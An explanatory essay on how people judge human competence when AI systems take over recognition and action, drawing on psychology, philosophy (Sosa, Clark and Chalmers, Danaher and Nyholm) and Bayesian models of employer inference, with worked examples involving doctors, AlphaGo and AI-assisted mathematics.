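# How people attribute competence when recognition and action are delegated to AI systems

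## What competence means when recognition and action are delegated

Competence is a stable ability to succeed at a kind of task under normal conditions. Employers, patients, judges and colleagues cannot see it directly, so they infer it from what a person does. In most work they hardly notice making this inference, such as when they conclude that a surgeon whose patients recover is a good surgeon. AI systems make this inference less reliable. A radiologist may now work with software that finds the tumour on the scan, and a programmer with software that both finds and repairs the fault in the code. The result still goes out under the person's name and is often better than before, but it no longer shows clearly what the person can do. Philosophers, psychologists, economists, medical researchers and courts have reached different answers about who holds the competence in such cases.

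### Why a success counts as evidence

Performance is what a person does on one occasion. It varies with luck, health, the difficulty of the case and the help available, so a single success or failure is weak evidence of competence. A student may guess the right answer, for example. The definition also includes the words "under normal conditions", so failing to land in a hurricane does not make someone a bad pilot. It leaves open whether a doctor's normal conditions include an AI system that is always switched on, and much of the disagreement about AI and competence starts with that question.

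A success is evidence of ability because able people succeed more often than others. Suppose that half of doctors are strong and get a certain yes/no diagnosis right 95% of the time, while the other half are weak and get it right 65% of the time. If the hospital knows nothing about a new doctor, the chance that the doctor is strong is 50%. One correct diagnosis raises that chance to only 59%. Ten in a row raise it to about 98%, because a strong doctor is about 44 times as likely as a weak one to get all ten right.

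If every doctor is given an AI system and signs whatever it produces, strong and weak doctors will have identical records. Ten correct answers then leave the newcomer's chance of being strong at 50%. The doctors are as able as they were before, but their records are no longer evidence of their ability.

People want that evidence because they use it to predict. Attribution theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people explain behaviour. According to Macmillan's textbook chapter *Inferring Cause and Effect in the Social World*, people who attribute an outcome to a stable cause, such as ability, expect the same outcome next time, while people who attribute it to a passing cause do not. The chapter cites a 1975 study in which the psychologist Carol Dweck looked at how schoolchildren explained their own poor results in mathematics. Boys tended to blame a lack of effort or a bad teacher,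 while girls tended to blame a lack of mathematical ability. Only the girls' explanation implied that they would keep doing badly.

An AI system is hard to place in this scheme because it is a stable cause outside the person. A hospital that keeps its software can expect the same results next year, but another hospital that hires one of its doctors cannot expect those results unless it also buys the software.

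### From a flag to an agent

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of design standards, defines automation as a device or system independently doing what a human used to do. That might be a whole job or a small part of one. "A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation" (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response, and carrying out the response. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, and can automate one while leaving the rest to people.

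Treating a hospital patient who is developing a blood infection involves four steps: acquiring information such as temperature, pulse and blood tests, analysing it to see that the results together point to infection, choosing an antibiotic, and giving it. Here, recognition means the first two steps and action means the last two. Recognition is delegated when an AI system, in place of a person, notices and interprets what matters in the case, and action is delegated when the system carries out the response.

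A tool that only flags would mark the patient's chart, and the doctor would still have to decide whether the alarm is real. A tool that recommends would name the infection and propose a drug, but the doctor would make the final decision. An agent would order the drug. The move from flagging to recommending may matter more for judging competence than the move from recommending to acting. *Impacts of machine learning on work*, which applies the four stages to machine learning, treats analysis and choice together as matching an action to given input conditions. In much expert work, textbooks give the response once someone has recognised the case, so a tool that supplies the diagnosis does most of what the doctor was trained to do.

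Programming has moved furthest towards using agents. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, unveiled Claude Ship, a service whose agents review proposed changes to a program, fix problems in them and can approve them. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reported the company's warning that the service may miss bugs and security vulnerabilities. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, drew on the company's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing to report that Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September, and that its engineers increasingly "direct and review" that work instead of writing it line by line. Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 average. The filing does not define a contribution, but under any definition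 the increase does not mean that the engineers became 45 times as able.

Reviewing is also limited by the time it takes. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) calculated in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even the company's non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### One doctor, three measures

When a person delegates recognition and action to an AI system, her competence can mean three different things. Unaided performance is how well she does the task without AI. Assisted performance is how well she and the AI do it together. Supervisory competence is the ability to tell when the AI is wrong and correct it, without overriding it when it is right.

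An invented case shows how far these can come apart. On a yes/no task, a doctor alone is right 80% of the time and an AI system 90%. Working with the system, the doctor catches 30% of its errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct answers. Over 1,000 cases it goes like this:

| | AI right (900 cases) | AI wrong (100 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor accepts the answer | 882 right | 70 wrong |
| Doctor overrides the answer | 18 wrong | 30 right |

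Together they get 912 cases right, or 91.2%. In symbols, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and the doctor catches a share *c* of its errors and wrongly overrides a share *o* of its correct answers, assisted performance is

*a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c* = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.912.

The doctor's own score of 80% is not used in this calculation. An observer who credits the doctor with the full 91.2% is mostly crediting the AI, which would have scored 90% alone. The doctor still adds 1.2 points, despite scoring lower than the AI.

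The 1.2 points are hard to detect from results alone. Suppose a colleague signs every output unread and so scores 90%. To tell the two doctors apart with the confidence researchers usually require, a hospital would need more than 9,000 cases from each. Telling an unaided doctor who scores 80% from one who scores 90% takes about 200 cases each.

Competence at supervising an AI also depends on the AI, so someone who supervised last year's system well may supervise this year's badly without having changed. The doctor helps only if the errors caught outnumber the correct answers spoiled, that is, if (1 − *a*)*c* is greater than *ao*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the share of its errors the doctor catches, and *o* is the share of its correct answers the doctor wrongly overrides. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, *c* must be more than nine times *o*, and a doctor who catches 30%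 of errors and overrides 2% of correct answers meets that condition. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same doctor lowers the combined accuracy to 97.3%, and would have to cut wrong overrides from 2% to about 0.3% to break even.

### Errors, habits and lost skills

The 70 errors that the doctor let through and the 18 that the doctor introduced are different failures. Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong and the person could have known better. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring the AI when following it would have improved the result, so all 18 wrong overrides count as under-reliance. How many of the 70 count as over-reliance depends on what the doctor could have known. If the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, the doctor working alone would have correctly judged about 80 of the 100 cases that the AI got wrong. With the AI, the doctor caught only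 30, so the doctor could have avoided at least 50 of the errors that got through. The rest were probably beyond the doctor, and it would be odd to call them failures of supervision.

In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) define over-reliance more broadly, to include delegating tasks that a person should not delegate. They stress that over-reliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. One doctor may trust the system completely and still check its answers because the hospital requires it, while another may distrust the system but accept its answers because the waiting room is full. They trace the distinction between over-reliance and under-reliance to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), who called them misuse and disuse. Under-reliance can occur when people overrate their own ability, or when they distrust the system after seeing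 it make a mistake.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching and checking for oneself, whereas over-reliance is an act. If the machine never erred, the bias would do no harm and nobody would notice it. This is one reason why a long run of good results provides so little evidence about the supervisor's competence.

Cognitive offloading is a broader and more neutral term for using something outside the head, such as a shopping list, to reduce the mental work a task demands. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which people do better at the time but later remember or can do less of the offloaded material without help. It contrasts this with two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Offloading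 may therefore cause a loss of skill, but researchers need separate evidence to show that it has.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of use. Failure to acquire skill means never gaining an ability because the AI did the tasks that would have taught it. A researcher can look for deskilling by testing experienced doctors before and after the AI is introduced. The same test cannot detect a trainee's failure to acquire a skill, because the trainee did not have the skill to begin with, so the researcher needs to compare that trainee with others who learned without the AI.

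It also matters which abilities people lose. Margondai and colleagues report that automation in aviation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their awareness of the situation, their diagnosis of failures and their sense of what to do next. Most of the weakened abilities involve recognition, and a supervisor needs them to catch a machine's errors. If the pattern held for AI, delegation would weaken the ability people need to supervise it, though the evidence for this is contested. Ibrahim and colleagues add that some losses are tolerable. Few people mind losing mental arithmetic, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Ibrahim and colleagues worry instead about broad abilities such as critical reasoning, which people also use to judge whether the machine is right.

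### Who gets the credit

Observers rarely see a table of caught and missed errors. They see a person and a good result, and may know that an AI system contributed to it. Psychologists have described two habits of judgment that shift estimates of the person's competence in opposite directions.

Harold Kelley, an American social psychologist, held that people give a cause less weight in explaining an effect if other causes are also present. *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle* (Pirok, 1983) quotes this discounting principle from Kelley's 1973 paper. Applied to competence, discounting means giving a person less credit for a success because another sufficient cause was present. A writer therefore loses little credit for using a spelling checker, which could not have written the report alone, but a great deal for using an AI system that could have written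 all of it.

Discounting is reasonable up to a point. The hospital that learned nothing from ten AI-produced answers was discounting them correctly. But full discounting only returns the observer to the starting belief, which in that example was a 50% chance that the newcomer is strong. An observer who rates an AI user lower than a complete stranger must be drawing on something else, such as a belief that weaker doctors are the ones who turn to the AI.

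This affects how to interpret the AI-use penalty, which is the lower rating, pay or chance of being hired that people receive because they used AI, even when the work is equal. If the comparison is with someone who produced the same work unaided, it may be fair to rate the AI user's own ability lower, because the AI user has given less evidence of it.

The opposite habit, which psychologists call correspondence bias, is to infer lasting traits from behaviour that the circumstances could fully explain. The Decision Lab, a behavioural-science firm, describes this bias in its guide to attribution theory as the reverse of Kelley's principle and says it shows more clearly in Western cultures. An observer with this bias sees 91.2% and concludes that the doctor is excellent, even though the software would have scored 90% with almost anyone.

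It is not obvious which habit should prevail. Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977), in *Discounting in Multicausal Attribution*, ran experiments whose results did not fit Kelley's account, and proposed that people look for causes only until they have found enough to explain the outcome, then ignore or dismiss the rest. Their subjects also discounted less when the experimenters motivated them more strongly and confronted them with their discounting. If the proposal is right, credit would depend a good deal on whether an observer hears about the AI or the doctor first, because the observer might stop there and give the other no credit.

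People who delegate work to an AI system also judge their own competence. Calibration is the match between how well people think they did and how well they did, and it can fail even when every answer is right. Kim, Yu and Yi (2026) argue in *The LLM Fallacy* that users of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, take assisted output as proof of their own independent competence. The text is fluent, the process that produced it is hidden, and a long exchange of prompts and drafts blurs who contributed what. This mistake differs from automation bias because it concerns the user's own competence and would remain even if the machine were always correct. The argument is conceptual and has not been tested in an experiment by Kim, Yu and Yi, so it is best read as a testable hypothesis.

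### What each kind of evidence can measure

Philosophical argument can show whether a rule for assigning credit gives sensible results across cases, though it doesn't measure anything. Economists build formal models to work out what a rational employer could learn from AI-assisted work, and their conclusions are only as reliable as the models' assumptions. The models can also include career concerns, a worker's incentive to appear capable to those who decide on future jobs and pay. This incentive may lead a worker to hide the AI or to override it just to appear capable.

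Rating experiments hold the work fixed and change only what observers know about the AI, so they can show whether that knowledge lowers observers' opinions. Experiments and data from the labour market can show whether anyone loses a job or money because of such opinions. To measure calibration, researchers ask users how well they did and compare the answers with their scores.

Controlled trials with professionals come closest to the example of the invented doctor. Using cases with known answers, researchers can measure performance with and without the AI. They can also measure supervisory competence if they record what people do when the AI is wrong, but this measure is mostly noise if the AI makes too few errors during the trial. Randomised tests that later take the AI away can detect lost or missing skills, though usually over weeks or months rather than a career.

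Workplace records have the scale and real stakes that trials lack. Anthropic, for instance, analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, from some 235,000 people, looking for early signs of whether people without formal coding experience can direct it through complex work. But people in such records chose when to use the AI, so any differences between users and non-users may have existed beforehand. Court cases and professional rules record whom the law holds to a standard of competence, but a lawyer or doctor can owe that competence to a client or patient without having it.

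## Philosophical arguments about whose competence it is

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Because AlphaGo couldn't place the stones itself, a DeepMind employee sat opposite Lee and placed them where the program recommended. In *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, Nyholm asks whether this employee, who physically made the moves that beat a champion, had gained the ability to beat one.

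Aja Huang, who placed the stones for AlphaGo in its four wins over Lee Sedol, had helped write the program and was a strong amateur player himself. He was clearly competent, but it is less clear whose competence the wins showed. Some philosophers would credit Huang only if the wins came from his own ability. Others would treat him and the program as a single thinking system, or would credit the program alone. Others think that people who work with AI can have a new kind of competence, in delegating work and checking it.

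### Success through one's own ability

The American philosopher Ernest Sosa, in *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), judges a performance as one might judge an archer's shot, by whether the arrow hit the target, whether the archer shot skilfully, and whether the arrow hit because the archer shot skilfully. If one gust of wind pushes a skilful shot off course and a second pushes it back, the arrow hits the target, but not because of the archer's skill. Sosa calls a success "apt" when it comes from the performer's competence, and he defines knowledge as apt belief, a belief that is true because of the believer's competence.

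In *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (2012), the British philosopher Duncan Pritchard argues that reliable success is not enough for knowledge, and that a person's own ability must also account for a significant part of that success. In his example, a man called Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose readings vary at random. Whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating until the room matches the reading. Temp's success isn't luck, since he is always right and, with the helper there, could not easily be wrong, but he has no ability to tell the temperature himself.

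Temp's thermometer is broken, and its readings are correct only because a helper adjusts the room to match them. A good diagnostic AI system, by contrast, has to match its diagnosis to the patient's condition. If the thermometer worked, Temp would know the temperature. Similarly, a doctor who reads a correct diagnosis from a reliable system may well know what is wrong with the patient. This does not show that the doctor can diagnose, because being able to find the answer requires much more than knowing it.

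Jennifer Lackey objects in *Why We Don't Deserve Credit for Everything We Know* (2007) that hardly anyone could meet Sosa's standard. A visitor to Chicago asks a passer-by the way to the Sears Tower. The visitor now knows the way, but owes that knowledge almost entirely to the passer-by. A family doctor depends on the laboratory's blood count in much the same way. John Greco answers with a football example. A player who taps in an easy goal after a brilliant pass deserves some credit for scoring, even if the passer deserves more, but a player who scores because the ball happened to bounce off his head deserves none. The player's contribution can be small, as long as it comes from ability.

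Greco's reply allows the family doctor some credit but leaves open how small a contribution can be and still earn it. The invented doctor who raised an AI's accuracy from 90% to 91.2% used ability in recognising 30 of its errors. A colleague who signs everything without reading it uses none, and Huang's part in the match was similar. Anyone who could read a position from a screen and place a stone there would have won the same four games, so Huang's own skill at Go, though real, doesn't explain the wins.

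### Otto's notebook and the cockpit

Andy Clark and David Chalmers, in *The Extended Mind* (1998), describe Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art, he looks in the notebook, finds that the museum is on 53rd Street, and sets off. A second character, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked. They hold that if a process would count as thinking inside the head, it should also count when part of it takes place outside.

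Clark and Chalmers applied this only to tools that meet certain conditions, as Otto's notebook does. Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without it, he can easily find things in it, and he automatically trusts what he finds. They were less sure about a fourth condition, that Otto consciously accepted the information in the past and that it is in the notebook for that reason.

A chatbot on a phone can be as constantly available and as easy to consult as the notebook, but it fails the condition about past acceptance because people mostly use it to get answers they have never seen. Someone who accepts whatever the system produces fully meets the condition about trust, but that person has automation bias. A supervisor who checks every answer is treating the system as an outside source, and so has a weaker claim to its abilities. A defender could reply that people also trust their own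 memories by default and doubt them only when something seems odd, which is roughly how a sensible supervisor treats a good system.

Clark argues in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that people have always built thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, so the fear that AI will replace human thought rests on too narrow a view of what human thought is. One of his examples is Go, where human players began to make more original moves after programs had overtaken them. He also thinks people will have to become better at judging what to trust and when, which fits the careful supervisor better than Otto.

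Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that Clark and Chalmers confuse being connected to a process with being part of it. The kidneys can filter blood only if the heart pumps it, but the heart does not filter blood. In the same way, Otto's notebook may affect his thinking without being part of it. Clark replies that no single neuron thinks either. He argues that a neuron is part of a mind because of what it does in a larger system, and he claims only the same for the notebook.

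An employer does not need to settle that dispute, because what matters in hiring is whether the candidate will still have the tool. Otto always carries his notebook, but Huang could play at AlphaGo's level only while DeepMind ran AlphaGo for him.

Edwin Hutchins studied a whole cockpit, which let him avoid the question of where one person's mind ends. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (1995), he followed the crew of an airliner as it slowed to land. The pilots must extend the wing flaps at particular speeds, which depend on the aircraft's weight. They find the card for that weight and set small markers, called speed bugs, at those speeds on the rim of the airspeed dial. A pilot then only has to see where the needle is relative to the next marker. In Hutchins's sense, the cockpit remembers the speeds, although neither pilot needs to keep the numbers in mind.

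Nyholm considers a similar view of AI, in which the technology enhances a group rather than its individual members. This fits the Go match well, since DeepMind as a whole could certainly beat Lee. But it does not help in judging individuals, because an airline can know that its pilots and automation together land planes safely without knowing which pilot to promote.

### AlphaGo as the achiever

Kieval argues in *Artificial achievements* (2023) that AlphaGo's win was its own achievement. He relies on the philosopher Gwen Bradford's definition of an achievement as, roughly, a difficult process that competently produces a result. Systems such as AlphaGo often succeed by novel and insightful processes that even their designers cannot follow, so Kieval credits the achievement to the system.

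AlphaGo's designers, the most obvious other candidates for credit, have a weak claim to its individual moves. The system trained on thousands of human games and then on millions of games against itself. Danaher and Nyholm (2020) point out in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* that its strategies surprised the people who built it. Building a machine that could win was a considerable feat, but the designers did not work out how to beat Lee Sedol.

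*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) objects that machines cannot decide, choose or act. They only execute processes, so if an achievement needs an agent, AlphaGo achieved nothing.

Competence, however, may not need an agent. AlphaGo had a stable ability to win at Go under normal conditions, whether or not it ever chose anything. Nyholm lists several definitions of intelligence that leave out consciousness, including Peter Railton's definition of it as a capacity for solving problems. Luciano Floridi, by contrast, says that AI systems reach goals without any intelligence. On either view, AlphaGo can do the task. Calling its win an achievement is harder, because Bradford explains difficulty in terms of effort, and it is unclear what effort would be for a program.

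Bradford thinks achievements are valuable because they exercise distinctively human capacities. Kieval raises the further problem that an AI system's achievements might then have no value of that kind. AlphaGo's win would then be its own achievement but not a reason to admire it.

### Skill in delegating and checking

Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, later wrote that machines would take over the more menial kinds of thinking and free people for creativity and beauty. The philosopher J. Adam Carter found this attractive until ChatGPT wrote a philosophy answer he would have given a B. In *Leave it to the Machines?* (2023), on a Cardiff University blog, he argues that machines will do more than menial work, so people need "delegative skills", which are skills in delegating to AI reliably and in a way that fits a good human life. These skills therefore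 include knowing what to keep for oneself even when a machine could do it.

Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, call a similar ability "orchestration expertise", which means guiding, assessing and answering for work one may be unable to do oneself. Their main example is Maya, a pseudonym for a real accountant at a restaurant chain whom one of them met through consulting work. Her managers gave her three months to build a live revenue system in Power BI, a data program she had never used. At first she pasted in ChatGPT's code, and nothing worked. She did better once she began asking which steps to take instead of requesting the finished product. Other professionals in a WhatsApp group also helped her, including a financial controller in Mexico City who showed her how he structured his data.

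Maya still cannot program as a trained programmer can, but after fifteen years in restaurant accounting she can tell when the results are wrong by comparing them with her Excel reports and the company's books. The AI sometimes gives her figures for a whole year when she asked for particular days, and she notices. She is competent to supervise the delegated task without being able to do it herself. This is a single case from a consultant's files, so it shows that the combination is possible but is little evidence of how common it is.

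Wood and Rebera make a stronger claim for what people contribute. They imagine a security system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard looks at the video, sees no weapon, and prevents a tragedy without knowing how the system works. Wood and Rebera think that people can respond to a situation in ways that nobody can write down as rules, and they conclude that machines cannot match these responses. That inference is weak, because AlphaGo learned its best moves without anyone writing them down as rules. The guard may be a better judge than today's system, but the fact that judgment cannot be written down as rules does not guarantee that the guard will remain better.

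### Whether checking can survive without practice

Rousse and Scapini admit that orchestration depends on a feel for the work that people have so far gained by doing it. If AI takes over the junior jobs where they gained it, the supply of good supervisors may run out. Some evidence, though contested, suggests that people also lose skills they already have.

How serious this is may depend on what people delegate. When they delegate making something, checking the result can be a separate and easier skill. A restaurant critic who cannot bake a soufflé can still judge one by tasting it, and Maya could likewise check code she could not have written by comparing its totals with her books. But checking delegated recognition mostly means doing the recognition again. A radiologist who wants to know whether the AI missed a tumour has to look for the tumour, which is the task the AI took over. The skill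 of checking is therefore unlikely to last much longer than the skill of recognising.

Even Maya's method will work only for a limited time. She learned to make her Excel reports long before ChatGPT, and a successor who has only used the new system might have nothing independent to compare it with.

Rousse and Scapini's remedy is an apprenticeship that includes AI from the start. Novices would compare the system's output with known examples, study a shared library of its failures, and hear from experienced people why a particular answer is good or bad. A trainee accountant would need "enough first-order training" to sense when something is wrong, but would not have to do every reconciliation by hand. Rousse and Scapini call the proposal exploratory and do not say how much training is enough. The apprenticeship also depends on mentors, and only the first of them will have learned their trade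 without AI, so some first-hand practice probably has to continue in every generation.

Mathematics offers a way round this that few other professions have, because a machine can do the checking. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP≠VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s about which quantities a computer can calculate efficiently. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the proofs came with code in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. He regards this as more certain than the checking that journals normally demand. People still have to make sure that the statement in Lean is the one they wanted to prove, and to decide what is worth proving. Those tasks also take mathematical understanding, but they differ from the line-by-line checking that a supervisor of AI might expect to do.

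### The achievement gap

Danaher and Nyholm ask what people lose when machines take over the skilled part of their work. Achievement, they argue, helps to make work meaningful, and four things bear on how great an achievement is:

- how valuable the result is
- how significant the person's causal contribution was, and in particular whether the result was more than luck
- how much the person committed to it, in effort, time, attention or stress
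- how voluntarily the person acted

They weigh these factors together, so a person can achieve something without scoring highly on all of them. Mozart's operas would be no less an achievement if he had written them easily, and someone who runs a marathon at gunpoint has still run a marathon. To illustrate causal contribution, they compare a lottery winner with Bill Gates. Gates had plenty of luck, but his wealth also came from his programming and management, whereas the lottery winner only bought a ticket.

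AI can reduce the first three factors at once. Danaher and Nyholm are most worried about work in which a machine plans and a person carries out the plan, as in a warehouse where software chooses each worker's route. They see less danger when people design the product and machines build it, but AlphaGo shows that even designers can lose their connection to the result. They call the lost opportunities for achievement an "achievement gap", by analogy with the responsibility gap, in which a machine causes harm and nobody seems to be to blame.

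Huang's job was purely to follow orders, and it shows a weakness in the factor of causal contribution. He placed the stones exactly where AlphaGo's output indicated, and doing that reliably beat Lee, so his contribution was more than luck. If that were enough, he would qualify, as would Temp. He is excluded because his part was too trivial to be significant, but Danaher and Nyholm say much less about what makes a contribution significant than about luck.

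An achievement gap also differs from a loss of competence. A pilot who lets the autopilot land the aircraft achieves less that day but may be just as able to land it. Commitment, in particular, has more to do with how much praise someone deserves than with how able they are. An amateur may struggle far more than a professional to finish the same marathon, but people don't conclude from this that the amateur is the better runner.

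Critics have mostly questioned how large the gap is or whether "gap" is the right word. Tigard, in *Workplace automation without achievement gaps*, agrees that achievements are under threat but denies that this leaves any gap in responsibility. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, separates the weak claim that some achievements will disappear from the strong claim that work as a whole will offer fewer of them. Only the strong claim is alarming, and supporting it requires evidence that automation will remove more opportunities than it creates. Scripter argues that opportunities for achievement may spread, or that workers may swap old achievements for new ones. Maya's revenue system would be an example of a new achievement. Scripter also doubts that warehouse picking was ever much of an achievement, and thinks people who take orders from software have lost autonomy.

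Danaher and Nyholm themselves considered another reply, which is to give the credit to the team. They point out that many of the greatest human achievements were collective. But they suspect that this will not console a worker whom the machine has left with a marginal role in the team, unless the remaining task still feels essential.

### Three authors and a spanning tree

On the day of the VP≠VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026). A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network. The new algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without random choices. According to Aaronson, a randomised method had already reached that speed and the best deterministic method was extremely close, but closing the gap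 had been a major open problem for decades. His wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it. The three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". They said they had carefully verified the work, then simplified and clarified it.

On Sosa's account there are two successes here, the discovery and the confirmation that the algorithm works. The authors themselves say the discovery did not come from their ability. Their ability did produce the confirmation, which few people could have provided. Huang, by contrast, confirmed nothing about AlphaGo's moves, and almost anyone could have taken his place.

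Clark and Chalmers's conditions reverse the ranking of the two cases. Huang placed every stone where AlphaGo indicated, while the three authors checked what they received, so by the condition of automatic trust Huang has the better claim to the machine's ability. That is a good reason not to use the condition as a test of competence. Hutchins's approach avoids this difficulty by attributing the discovery to the authors and the model together. *From Authorial Mathematics to Studio Mathematics* (2026) develops this kind of view for mathematics. It proposes recording which parts of a proof came from informal suggestion, computation or formal checking, and it separates credit from responsibility, so that a person can answer for a paper's claims after delegating the formal checking.

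Kieval's argument applies to Astra at least as well as to AlphaGo, because the human authors attribute the main ideas to the machine. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) also holds that credit should depend on causal intellectual contribution, not on who wrote the paper. But it warns that, without detailed records, no one may be able to tell a machine's discovery from a human idea that the machine has reworked. Astra's case differs from AlphaGo's because a Go win is complete whether or not anyone understands it, whereas mathematicians usually want to understand why a theorem is true. The human authors supplied some of that understanding by simplifying the argument.

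The two cases differ most if competence now means skill in delegating and checking. In his role, Huang had nothing to delegate and no power to overrule the program. Khanna, Putterman and Song did the checking that Rousse and Scapini describe, using expertise they had built up before the model existed. It is less clear that they showed much skill in framing the task, because the problem was famous and anyone with access to the model could have asked it the same question.

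A university considering hiring one of the authors does not have to decide which philosopher is right. If it wants to know what he could prove without the model, it needs evidence of the kind of success Sosa describes, and this paper contains little of it. If he will also have the model in his new job, his results with it are a better guide, provided the university can tell what he adds to them.

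The university can see the difference only because the authors disclosed it. Without their statement, the paper would have contained the same theorem, and a hiring committee would have taken it as evidence of rare inventiveness. *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI* (2026) compares two hypothetical, identical papers, one written without AI and the other entirely by AI. It argues that a published proof used to document somebody's thinking, but that this was more a convention of mathematical life than a necessary connection.

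## Economic models of judging ability from AI-assisted work

A hiring committee that knows a mathematician used AI still has to guess what he could have done without it. Economists model how accurate such a guess can be. Their models assume an observer who knows how often people of each ability succeed and how much AI helps them. Real employers rarely know this, so the models serve more as a standard for judging employers than as a description of them.

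### What one success is worth

Suppose that half of a firm's workers are able. Without AI, able workers complete a certain task 90% of the time and the others 50% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after new evidence, gives the chance that a worker who succeeds is able:

(0.5 × 0.90) / (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.50) = 0.64.

One success therefore raises the chance from 50% to 64%. If everyone gets an AI system that lifts the success rates to 97% and 90%, one success raises the chance to only 52%. The employer then needs about eight successes with AI to learn as much as from one success without it. Failures are rarer but still informative, because a worker who fails with the AI has a 23% chance of being able.

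Even after this discounting, the estimate is slightly above 50%. It cannot fall lower while able workers succeed at least as often as the others, unless the employer also has a belief about who uses AI. If 40% of able workers use it and 80% of the others do, the chance that a successful worker known to have used AI is able is

(0.4 × 0.97) / (0.4 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.90) = 0.35.

Before seeing any work, the employer would have put a known AI user at 33%, and the success raised that estimate by two points. The user would need ten successes in a row to get back above 50%.

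| What the employer knows about a success | Chance that the worker is able |
|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 64% |
| Everybody uses AI | 52% |
| Some use AI, and this worker did | 35% |
| Some use AI, and this worker did not | 84% |
| Some use AI, and the employer cannot tell who | 53% |

If the pattern of use were reversed, with 80% of able workers and 40% of the others using AI, a successful user would have a 68% chance of being able, and using AI would be a sign of ability. Which pattern holds depends on the workplace, so someone has to check.

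The gap between 84% and 35% gives users a strong reason not to disclose that they used AI. *AI and the research assistant* (2026) applies this idea to academic papers. If a single-author paper acknowledges AI, readers know who used it, but if a four-author paper does so without naming anyone, each author attracts only a quarter of the suspicion. The simplest version of the model therefore predicts that papers disclosing AI use will have more authors on average. Among economics working papers since 2022, those that disclosed AI use had only marginally more authors, and single-author papers disclosed it most often. Authors may still fear for their reputations, but that fear does not explain who discloses in the way the simple model predicts.

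AI can also make success more informative about ability. It helped weaker workers far more than able ones in the invented firm, but on a harder task it might raise able workers' success rate from 50% to 90% and the others' only from 30% to 35%, because using it well takes expertise. A worker who succeeded would then have a 72% chance of being able, up from 63% without AI. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) derives the general condition for applicants who write a pitch to an employer or investor. The quality of a pitch depends on expertise, effort, luck and a personal boost from AI, and AI makes pitches a better guide to expertise if experts get a much larger boost than novices. In the paper's experiments, giving applicants ChatGPT made screening 4% to 9% less accurate overall. But among applicants from non-English-speaking countries, experts gained more than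 novices, and accuracy rose.

### Missed evidence and different readings

*Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models what an observer could learn from watching an expert respond to the AI, beyond what the results show. In the model, noticing and interpreting, the two parts of recognition, are separate skills.

A doctor has to decide whether a patient is ill. The scan has two places to look, left and right, and each may show an abnormality. One of the two is the critical dimension, where an abnormality is present exactly when the patient is ill. An abnormality in the other place is noise. The doctor's attention skill is the chance that she sees an abnormality that is there, and she never sees one that isn't. She does not know for certain which place is critical, and her comprehension skill is the chance that she judges this correctly. The AI has its own levels of both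 skills. Under the model's assumptions, the doctor and the AI each diagnose illness only when they see an abnormality in the place they take to be critical.

Suppose the doctor diagnoses the patient as healthy and the AI classifies the patient as ill. Li and colleagues call the disagreement an attention difference if the AI has detected an abnormality in the place the doctor considers critical. Because neither ever detects an abnormality that isn't there, the doctor must have missed it, and she should change her diagnosis however skilled she is.

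If the AI has also found nothing in that place, its diagnosis must rest on an abnormality in the other one. The doctor and the AI then agree about what is in the place she was relying on but disagree about whether it is the critical one, which is a comprehension difference. She should defer to the AI only if her comprehension skill is below a threshold, which rises with the AI's comprehension skill. In one illustration, the AI identifies the critical place 77.5% of the time and the formula puts the threshold at about 79%, so a doctor who identifies it more often than that should keep her own diagnosis.

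The model fits a field study the paper cites, in which radiologists relied on AI more for lung cancer than for breast imaging. The difficulty in reading a lung scan is mostly spotting the nodule, whereas in breast imaging it is more often interpreting a visible abnormality. Lung and breast imaging differ in other ways too, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

### Why weaker experts ignore good advice

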